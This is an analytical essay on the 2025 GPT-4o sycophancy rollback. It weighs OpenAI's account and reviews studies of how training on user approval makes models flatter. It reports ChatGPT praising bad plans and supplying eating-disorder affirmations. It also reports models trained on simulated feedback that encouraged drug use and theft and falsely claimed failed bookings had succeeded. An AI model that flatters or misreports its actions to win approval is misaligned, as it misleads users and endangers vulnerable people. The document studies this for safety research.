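# Reproducing sycophancy from user feedback in open models, as evidence about the 2025 GPT-4o rollback

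## What happened in April 2025 and what OpenAI said caused it

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model heaped praise on users and endorsed bad and sometimes dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that a new training signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, had probably made the problem worse. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that training run, but researchers can train a model whose parameters anyone can download on user approval and see whether it changes in the same way. How much this tells them about GPT-4o depends on exactly what OpenAI claimed, which has more parts and more hedges than this summary includes.

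The behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or resistance. Enthusiasm about a good plan doesn't count. Some definitions also include an explanation of the behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for instance, uses the word for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. It seems better to define sycophancy only by what the model does, since the experiments are meant to find the cause.

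### How a chat model is made

A chat model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers then train it to do that in a stage called post-training.

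OpenAI described its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts of the incident. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives one or more scores, called reward signals, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal may come from a program that checks a sum, a model that grades answers for safety, or a model that has learned to predict which answers people will like. Preference training means any training on judgements of which answers people like better, whether through reinforcement learning or more direct methods.

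OpenAI runs several reward signals at once, and says that their relative weighting shapes the behaviour that comes out at the end. The simplest way to combine two of them is a weighted sum. If r₁ is the existing reward for an answer, r₂ is a score for user approval and w is the weight on that score, then the answer earns

R = r₁ + w · r₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on r₁ and 0.5 on r₂, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. When w is zero, the candid answer leads by 0.3. Each increase of 1 in w reduces that lead by 0.4, so training favours flattery once w exceeds 0.75, even though r₁ has not changed. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, so this example only illustrates how a new signal can outweigh an old one that is still in place.

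Whether outsiders can repeat any of this depends on what a developer releases. People can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and train them further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, its training recipe and the intermediate versions saved during training. GPT-4o is neither open-weight nor fully open. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface (API), where they can query the model but can't see the rewards used to train it.

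### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage over the weekend and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night, 27 April, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to soften the effect quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to a message from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation that same day, as Tangermann noted in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling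 Sycophant*, and the longer one on 2 May.

By then users had posted many examples on social media. One had pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius and, by the user's account, urged them to put $30,000 into it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this exchange as his favourite in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. In a more serious case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied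 them.

People picked these exchanges because they were striking, and by that point some users were trying to provoke such replies, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI did not dispute the general picture. It said the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What OpenAI said

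OpenAI wrote in its 29 April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had intended the update to improve the model's default personality. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model had drifted towards answers that were supportive but insincere. Willison called the post "relatively thin", which seems fair. "Short-term feedback" could mean a reward used in training, the results of user trials before release, or both, so someone who wanted to test the explanation would not know which to reproduce.

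The 2 May post is far more specific, and also more cautious. OpenAI explained that the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic when combined. Its one example was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

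OpenAI said that thumbs data amplified the shift, meaning that it enlarged a shift already under way, and stopped short of saying that the data caused the sycophancy. It also attributed the weakened primary reward to all the changes, including some that are not rewards, such as memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not explain how these would weaken a reward signal, and the mechanism is not obvious.

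The two posts also describe OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differently. On 29 April OpenAI described learning from this feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general, but on 2 May it described the reward based on it as new in this update. In his note on the longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Willison was surprised that the feedback appeared to be a new influence on the model, because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's descriptions can be true if earlier versions used the feedback in another way, such as to choose example answers for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI has not said whether they did, how it turned the feedback into a reward, or how much weight it gave that reward.

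### Five claims

OpenAI's account breaks into five claims, and an experiment on another model can reach some of them much better than others.

1. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Checking this takes no training at all. Given a body of feedback, a researcher can compare the answers people liked with the ones they disliked and see whether agreement predicts the thumb. "Sometimes" makes it an easy claim to satisfy, so the interesting quantity is how often. ChatGPT's own feedback is private, which leaves outsiders to collect thumbs elsewhere or to simulate them.

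2. Training on that feedback increases sycophancy. This is the claim most open to experiment. Researchers can train two copies of one model identically except for the user feedback and then compare them. A difference would show that the mechanism works in that model with that feedback. The size of the difference is a much poorer guide to GPT-4o than its direction.

3. The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal. A researcher can build a reward that discourages sycophancy, add user approval at rising weights and find the point where the restraint gives way. Whether OpenAI passed that point is a question about its own rewards, and it has not said what the primary one measures.

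4. Other changes, such as memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Outsiders can give an open model a memory feature and measure the effect. Fresher data is harder, because OpenAI did not describe the data. "May have contributed" is also loose enough that hardly any result could refute it.

5. The pre-release checks missed the problem. This is a claim about what OpenAI's staff ran and saw in April 2025, and only records or witnesses can confirm it. An experiment can answer a neighbouring question, which is whether checks of that kind overlook a model that researchers have deliberately made sycophantic.

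If experiments support claims 1 and 2, OpenAI's explanation would be plausible but could still be wrong, since a model may become sycophantic without user feedback. OpenAI also attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. If each change really did look harmless alone, an experimenter who tests them one at a time may find very little, and a null result would be only weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation. Separating the effects means training a version of the model with every combination of the changes, including none. For user feedback, memory and fresher data, that is eight versions, and OpenAI's "among others" implies that the real list was longer.

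### Why the update went out anyway

None of the first four claims explains why OpenAI decided to release the model to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI gave its reasons on 2 May. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and its release process had no evaluation dedicated to sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

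The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It agrees with OpenAI's own account on the main points. According to the investigation, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The investigation reports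 that OpenAI chose HH despite these concerns because of its performance on the metrics.

By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's post is less specific, listing "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track.

If this account is right, user approval could have pushed the model towards flattery at two points, first as a reward during training and then when staff chose among finished candidates partly by how much users liked them. Choosing the best-liked of several models is a weak form of optimisation, and it would tend to favour a sycophantic candidate even if no thumbs data had gone into the training. An experiment that reproduces only the reward leaves out this selection step.

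### What has come out since

Lawsuits have not yet revealed anything about the training run, but they may eventually add evidence, because courts and regulators can compel a company to hand over documents. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, but in its *Complaint* (2026) the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". On sycophancy, the complaint quotes OpenAI's own April 2025 post, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, so it cannot corroborate that post. A subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on 12 June 2026 looks more promising, because it demanded records on model sycophancy among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight more states sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI designed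 ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that win users' trust, but no court had established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

OpenAI's later statements do little to explain the cause either. The company says that GPT-5, the successor model, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, a figure repeated in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it does not show which change in training produced the drop, so it can't be used to infer what went wrong in April 2025.

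The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that teams at OpenAI went through the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is much firmer than "likely amplifying", and it is some reason to think that claim 2 holds for GPT-4o itself. But the article doesn't attribute the finding to a named person, gives no measurements, and mentions no comparison with a version trained without the signal. It is decent evidence that people at OpenAI came to believe this, but weaker evidence that they were right.

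The same reporting suggests that the sycophancy began before the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post from the Sunday of the incident in which Altman complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was called GG internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions, and the Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima also says the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy.

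An older use of user feedback might explain the sycophancy. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had trained 4o on which answer they preferred. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This account comes from excerpts of Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, on a personal page by ziyunli. Altman was still asking for "better use of user signals" in December 2025, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

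The sources for LUPO are anonymous, and OpenAI did not describe the method in either post. If the report is accurate, OpenAI added the thumbs reward to a model already shaped by users' preferences, so the March version of GPT-4o was not a baseline free of user feedback. A reproduction that adds user feedback to a model trained without any would then make a different change from the one OpenAI made in April 2025, and quite possibly a larger one.

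## Choosing whose approval to train on

Training an open model on user approval requires feedback data, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are private. An experimenter could persuade another company to share feedback from its product, download votes that other researchers have published, pay people to rate answers, or use simulated users, which are language models prompted to give the feedback a user would give. This choice largely determines what the experiment can find. If the raters don't prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings is unlikely to produce a sycophantic model, even if ChatGPT's users do prefer them.

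| Source of approval | Cost to an outsider | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private production feedback | Out of reach without a company's help | Real users with their own problems, reacting unprompted | Whether one product's users reward agreement |
| Public preference votes | Free | Real people, but often paid, and comparing answers side by side | Whether people choose the more agreeable of two answers |
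| Fresh ratings from recruited people | Thousands of pounds for a few hundred people | Real people discussing their own concerns, on request and for pay | What known individuals reward, and how a model trained on such ratings changes |
| Simulated users | Computing time | A language model's imitation of a person | What happens over many rounds of training, with the user's traits under the experimenter's control |

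Public votes usually compare two answers to the same request, whereas a ChatGPT thumb rates a single answer. Thumbs are therefore also affected by differences between requests, since a person who wants a finished poem admired is probably easier to please than one whose code won't run. If agreeable answers are more common in conversations where the user is easy to please, a model that learns to predict thumbs could learn that agreement earns approval, even if no user would choose agreement over a correction. Because comparisons hold the request constant, they are the cleaner test of claim 1, that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, but they miss this way in which thumbs could encourage sycophancy.

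### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer, with the other features held constant.

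Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer crowd-workers preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowd-workers also favoured truthful answers, and these results leave open which they would choose when a truthful answer contradicts the user.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive paragraph supporting each one. They scored these paragraphs with the preference model that provided the reward signal for training Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time. The preference model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake,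 the preference model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single short sentence, and the preference model may simply have rewarded detail. The 45% figure is stronger evidence, though it also comes from a severe test. The researchers instructed the model to deceive and kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic paragraph, so few ordinary answers would be as persuasive.

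Five crowd-workers then judged each pair of a sycophantic paragraph and an explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which the researchers expected to make their feedback more reliable. A ChatGPT user who gives a correction a thumbs-down may well be the person it corrects, so ratings from ChatGPT users could favour agreement more than these judgements did.

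Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised answers against the preference model, which didn't consistently score sycophantic answers higher. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and increasingly repeated users' mistakes. But when the researchers took an earlier model and kept only the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less and deferred less to the answers users suggested. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. So a preference for agreement in the feedback makes sycophancy after training more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

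### How strong the preference is, and where it appears

The HH-RLHF analysis did not distinguish agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), separated the two in HH-RLHF and two other public datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website see two answers, usually from different models, and vote for the better one. In Community Alignment, which was designed for studying differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

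The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model then graded each answer on a seven-step scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to the user's claim to 6 for explicit validation. If S⁺ is the score of the answer that the person preferred and S⁻ the score of the alternative, the measure is

gap = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) − Pr(S⁺ < S⁻)

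A gap of zero means people chose the more agreeable answer as often as the less agreeable one. For Community Alignment, where people chose among four answers, the team split each choice into pairs.

| Dataset | Gap | People preferred the more agreeable answer | People preferred the less agreeable answer | Both answers equally agreeable | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
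| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties account for much of the difference between these gaps. Excluding ties, people picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is a real but weak preference, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The preference for agreement looks even weaker when only undeserved agreement counts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also marked each answer that failed to challenge a claim in need of correction. The preferred answer was the only one in its pair to fail this way slightly more often than the rejected answer was, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also disliked answers that wrongly disputed a sound claim. In Chatbot Arena this dislike was 4.1 points, about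 twice the preference for undeserved agreement, so some of the apparent preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable dislike of needless argument.

These numbers depend on an imperfect grader. When the team repeated the grading with two other language models, all three found a positive gap in every dataset, but they often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated to which answer people preferred, they would shrink the measured gap, and the true preference would be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

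The averages also hide large differences between kinds of claim. On valid factual claims, where agreement is usually appropriate, the gap was about +14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena voters were much more likely to choose the more validating answer (+23.4%), while the gap was +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. One of the team's examples of a moral case is a tenant who wants to punish a negligent landlord with bad reviews from several accounts.

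The two datasets probably do differ, but the true value behind the −2.3% may not be negative. The team reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons and gave no margins of error for these splits. In a category of 100 comparisons where half are ties, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. That would be small enough to distinguish +23.4% from zero, but not −2.3%.

The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, it was −3.5%, so voters slightly favoured the answer that challenged the claim. When users were defensive about a contested claim, it was +18.8%. An average over all conversations could therefore miss a strong preference for flattery among defensive users. Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of these users.

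### Why the sign might depend on the instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because the raters were doing different jobs. Chatbot Arena voters ask their own questions and pick the answer they like. If the question contains a grievance, the voter is the one being validated or told they are in the wrong. Anthropic asked the HH-RLHF crowd-workers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, which may prompt some of the same feelings. Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about which values an answer expresses, which would give them less reason to reward an answer for taking the user's side.

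This could explain a change of sign even if all the raters had the same underlying values, because asking which answer they like is different from asking which is better. But the team did not test this explanation, and the datasets also differ in their claims, the models that produced the answers, and the raters' countries. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1%, so this way of collecting ratings did not remove the preference for undeserved agreement everywhere. A proper test would give similar people the same pairs of answers under different instructions.

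The explanation seems plausible enough to affect the choice of data. ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or down to answers in their own conversations, which is much closer to voting in Chatbot Arena than to the Community Alignment task. Someone who trained a model on Community Alignment and saw no rise in sycophancy would therefore learn little about ChatGPT.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human preference data teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right, though three of them also helped to build Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap. Claim 1, however, requires only that some feedback favour agreement, and the Chatbot Arena results support it. Small gaps could also still have large effects, since repeated training can magnify a small preference. The Meta team examined the human votes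 but did not train a model on them.

### Ratings from recruited people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained a model on human ratings in *PRISM-X* and then brought some of the raters back to try it. They started from PRISM, an earlier dataset that 1,500 people in 75 countries helped to create in 2023. Each person talked to several chat models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They were rating replies to their own messages, unlike the crowd-workers who judged other people's misconceptions.

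The researchers used these ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. One version learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Given a request x, a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

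Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other. The constant β controls how far the model can move away from the starting model. A second, personalised version also learned a small set of numbers for each rater, so it could answer each one differently.

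In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned. They had been born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: the pooled version, the personalised version, the original Llama model, and a Llama model that had received a description of the participant in its prompt. They did this four times, once on any subject, once on something they valued, once on a controversial topic, and once on their emotional wellbeing. The session took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour, or about £5,500 in total. This covered only the evaluation, since the training ratings already existed.

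On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pooled model, which was trained on other people's ratings as well as their own, 4.3 points above the original model. They rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original, so pooled training achieved most of the improvement. Researchers studying ChatGPT can therefore pool feedback from many users and still produce a model that individuals prefer.

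The trained models also behaved differently from models without this training. GPT-5.4, another language model, scored every answer from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement) and relationship-seeking (acting as a social peer, claiming shared experiences and encouraging an emotional connection). The trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking. They were also 0.46 points more specific and 0.11 less opinionated. Random variation is very unlikely to explain any of these differences.

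A change of half a point out of ten is modest, and it is not enough to make a model praise every business plan as genius. Still, it is direct evidence, from real people's ratings, for claim 2, that training on user feedback increases sycophancy.

Some doubt remains about what caused the rise in sycophancy. The trained models wrote longer answers, which leave more room for flattery, and the reported rise is not adjusted for length. None of the four models was trained on the same answers with shuffled preferences, a control that would have separated the effect of people's approval from the effect of further training on those answers. The method also differs from OpenAI's, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one reward among several in reinforcement learning.

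Kirk and colleagues also looked at which traits people rewarded in the new conversations, holding length and the other traits constant. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the changes in the trained models suggests that the added specificity contributed roughly 2.2 rating points, the sycophancy 1.1 and the relationship-seeking 0.7. If that is about right, people liked the trained models mainly because they gave more concrete answers. Sycophancy increased alongside this real improvement, so a company that looked only at approval would see the model getting better.

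Participants' ratings also differed from their behavior. The model a participant rated highest was the one they wrote to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice among four models. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and its data on how often users returned are therefore likely to be quite different signals, and an experiment that uses ratings reproduces only the thumbs feedback.

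### Replacing people with simulated users

Recruiting people again after every round of training soon becomes expensive, so simulated users would make most experiments of this kind much easier. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users work by repeating their study with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, stated values and description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with the models. The researchers didn't train any model on the simulated rankings, so the effect on training has to be inferred.

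When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did, though with only four models this is an easy test to pass. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. They picked a person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% of the time after holding their own. People's own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time.

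Simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, which is encouraging for a study of sycophancy. Among people, each extra point of sycophancy multiplied the odds that a model came first by 1.18, and the effect among simulated users was not significantly different. The two groups did differ significantly on relationship-seeking, which only people rewarded.

Other differences between GPT-4o and people were large. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed highest 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time, although the order was random. People had only a slight bias towards the last position. GPT-4o also tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent events. Its conversations about emotional wellbeing were especially uniform, although people's conversations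 on that topic were especially varied. This is worrying because some of the most harmful replies from the April 2025 model concerned users' mental health.

When GPT-4o simulated users, it also flattered the assistant much more than real people did. On the same kind of ten-point scale, people averaged 1.18 for sycophancy towards the assistant, and 90% of them got the lowest possible score. Simulated users averaged 3.41. They also wrote in polished prose and volunteered more about themselves. The assistants, in turn, scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy with simulated users than with people. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of training on human ratings, so comparing a model tested with people to one tested with simulated users could produce a spurious result.

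Kirk and colleagues estimated how one party's sycophancy in one turn predicted the other's in the next, taking into account how sycophantic each had already been. When the user was a person, a one-point rise in the user's sycophancy predicted a 0.15-point rise in the sycophancy of the model's next answer. When the user was simulated, it predicted a 0.08-point fall. The model's sycophancy predicted a small rise in the user's in both cases, so in conversations with people, each side's sycophancy tended to reinforce the other's. The researchers do not establish why models responded differently to simulated users.

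Simulated users could make a reproduction overstate or understate the effect, depending on what it measures. For single answers there is no strong reason to expect either, since simulated users value sycophancy about as much as people do. Their bias towards the answer shown first would add noise to rankings and weaken what the model learns from them, but a thumbs up or down on a single answer avoids that problem. For long conversations, simulated users like these would probably understate the effect, because the mutual escalation seen with people is missing. They would also reward a model less for acting like a friend. The absolute level of sycophancy might look too high, because the assistants flatter simulated users more to begin with, but much of that should cancel out when the experimenter tests the trained and untrained models on the same simulated users.

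All this applies to simulated users meant to resemble ordinary people. An experimenter can also make simulated users deliberately gameable, so that they approve when the model encourages a dangerous plan, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on such users can show what a model learns when flattery is rewarded, but it will overstate the effect if real users are harder to win over. Simulators more advanced than a prompted GPT-4o may also behave more like real people.

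### What remains unknown about ChatGPT's thumbs

Feedback from another chatbot's users would be the closest substitute for feedback from ChatGPT's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude users. It picks out conversations with "disempowerment potential", broadly a risk that the assistant undermines the user's own judgement or choices, and compares their thumbs-up rate with the rate across all rated conversations. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. So even a company with full access to its own ratings can find that users approve of a certain kind of conversation without knowing which part they approve of. Claude's users may also want different things from ChatGPT's.

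Public votes record how people choose between answers to the same request, but ChatGPT users mostly see one answer at a time. We therefore can't tell from these votes whether a flattering answer would have earned a thumbs-up on its own. Chatbot Arena voters also strongly rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, but their votes don't measure how often ChatGPT users make such claims.

Recruited raters have a different limitation, because researchers pay them to rate every conversation, while ChatGPT users can ignore the buttons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive a flattering answer and another 1,000 receive a candid one. The flattering answer gets 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, and the candid answer gets 10 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down. Approval among those who voted would be 80% for flattery and 40% for candour, even if most of the 975 people in each group who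 didn't vote would have preferred candour. Ratings from the PRISM-X participants could not reveal such a pattern, and simulated users give feedback whenever the experimenter asks for it.

OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing how many users press the feedback buttons, what kinds of conversation they rate, and how approval differs between agreeable and candid answers to similar requests. Outsiders have good evidence that people sometimes reward agreement they shouldn't, but know very little about how often ChatGPT's users did so in the feedback OpenAI used.

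## Training a model on simulated thumbs-up

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's own ratings can test claim 2, that training on user feedback increases sycophancy, by simulating the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained open-weight models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which appeared five months before the GPT-4o update. The trained models encouraged drug use and theft, endorsed extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. A peer-reviewed version (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

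This is probably the public experiment closest to the mechanism OpenAI described. Its obvious weakness is that the researchers chose the simulated users' preferences and made many of these users prefer harmful answers.

### The training loop

The procedure imitates a company that releases a chatbot, collects thumbs, retrains the model on them and releases the result. One round goes like this:

1. The current model holds conversations with simulated users, each beginning from a different starting prompt.
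2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rates the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
4. An algorithm called KTO adjusts the model to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.
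5. The adjusted model goes back to step 1.

In most runs, each round used 160 starting prompts per environment, with one conversation per prompt. Ten of those 160 conversations became thumbs-up examples and ten became thumbs-down examples. The team repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising.

The ratings in step 2 can be fractional. The rating model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gave 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 20%, the answer would score 6.7. Two answers that would both round to 7 can rank differently, so training can pick up small differences in approval.

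Williams and colleagues used this indirect method because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do. A side effect of ranking is that the top sixteenth gets a thumbs-up even when its ratings are lukewarm. In the first rounds, a reply that discouraged a bad plan slightly less firmly than usual could count as a success with a user who wanted encouragement.

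Repeating the cycle of rating and training probably matters a great deal. Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of ratings of other models' answers and saw only a modest rise in sycophancy. When the cycle repeats, users rate the model's own latest answers, so a small shift in one round changes the answers they rate in the next. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the repetition.

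Williams and colleagues report results for the version of the model that earned the highest ratings, reasoning that a developer would choose that one. Their "after training" results therefore reflect both training on approval and selection by approval, roughly the combination that OpenAI's staff described to the New York Times.

### How KTO learns from a single thumb

DPO, the method Kirk and colleagues used, needs two answers to the same request, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization in *KTO* for data where each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh the two differently.

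KTO starts from how much training has changed the probability of an answer y to a request x:

r = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

As in DPO, π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model. In a form equivalent to the one in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss for one answer is

thumbs-up: λ₁ · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

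thumbs-down: λ₂ · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

Here σ is the same function as in DPO, β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in r, and z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training reduces the average loss by raising the probability of liked answers beyond that general movement and lowering the probability of disliked ones.

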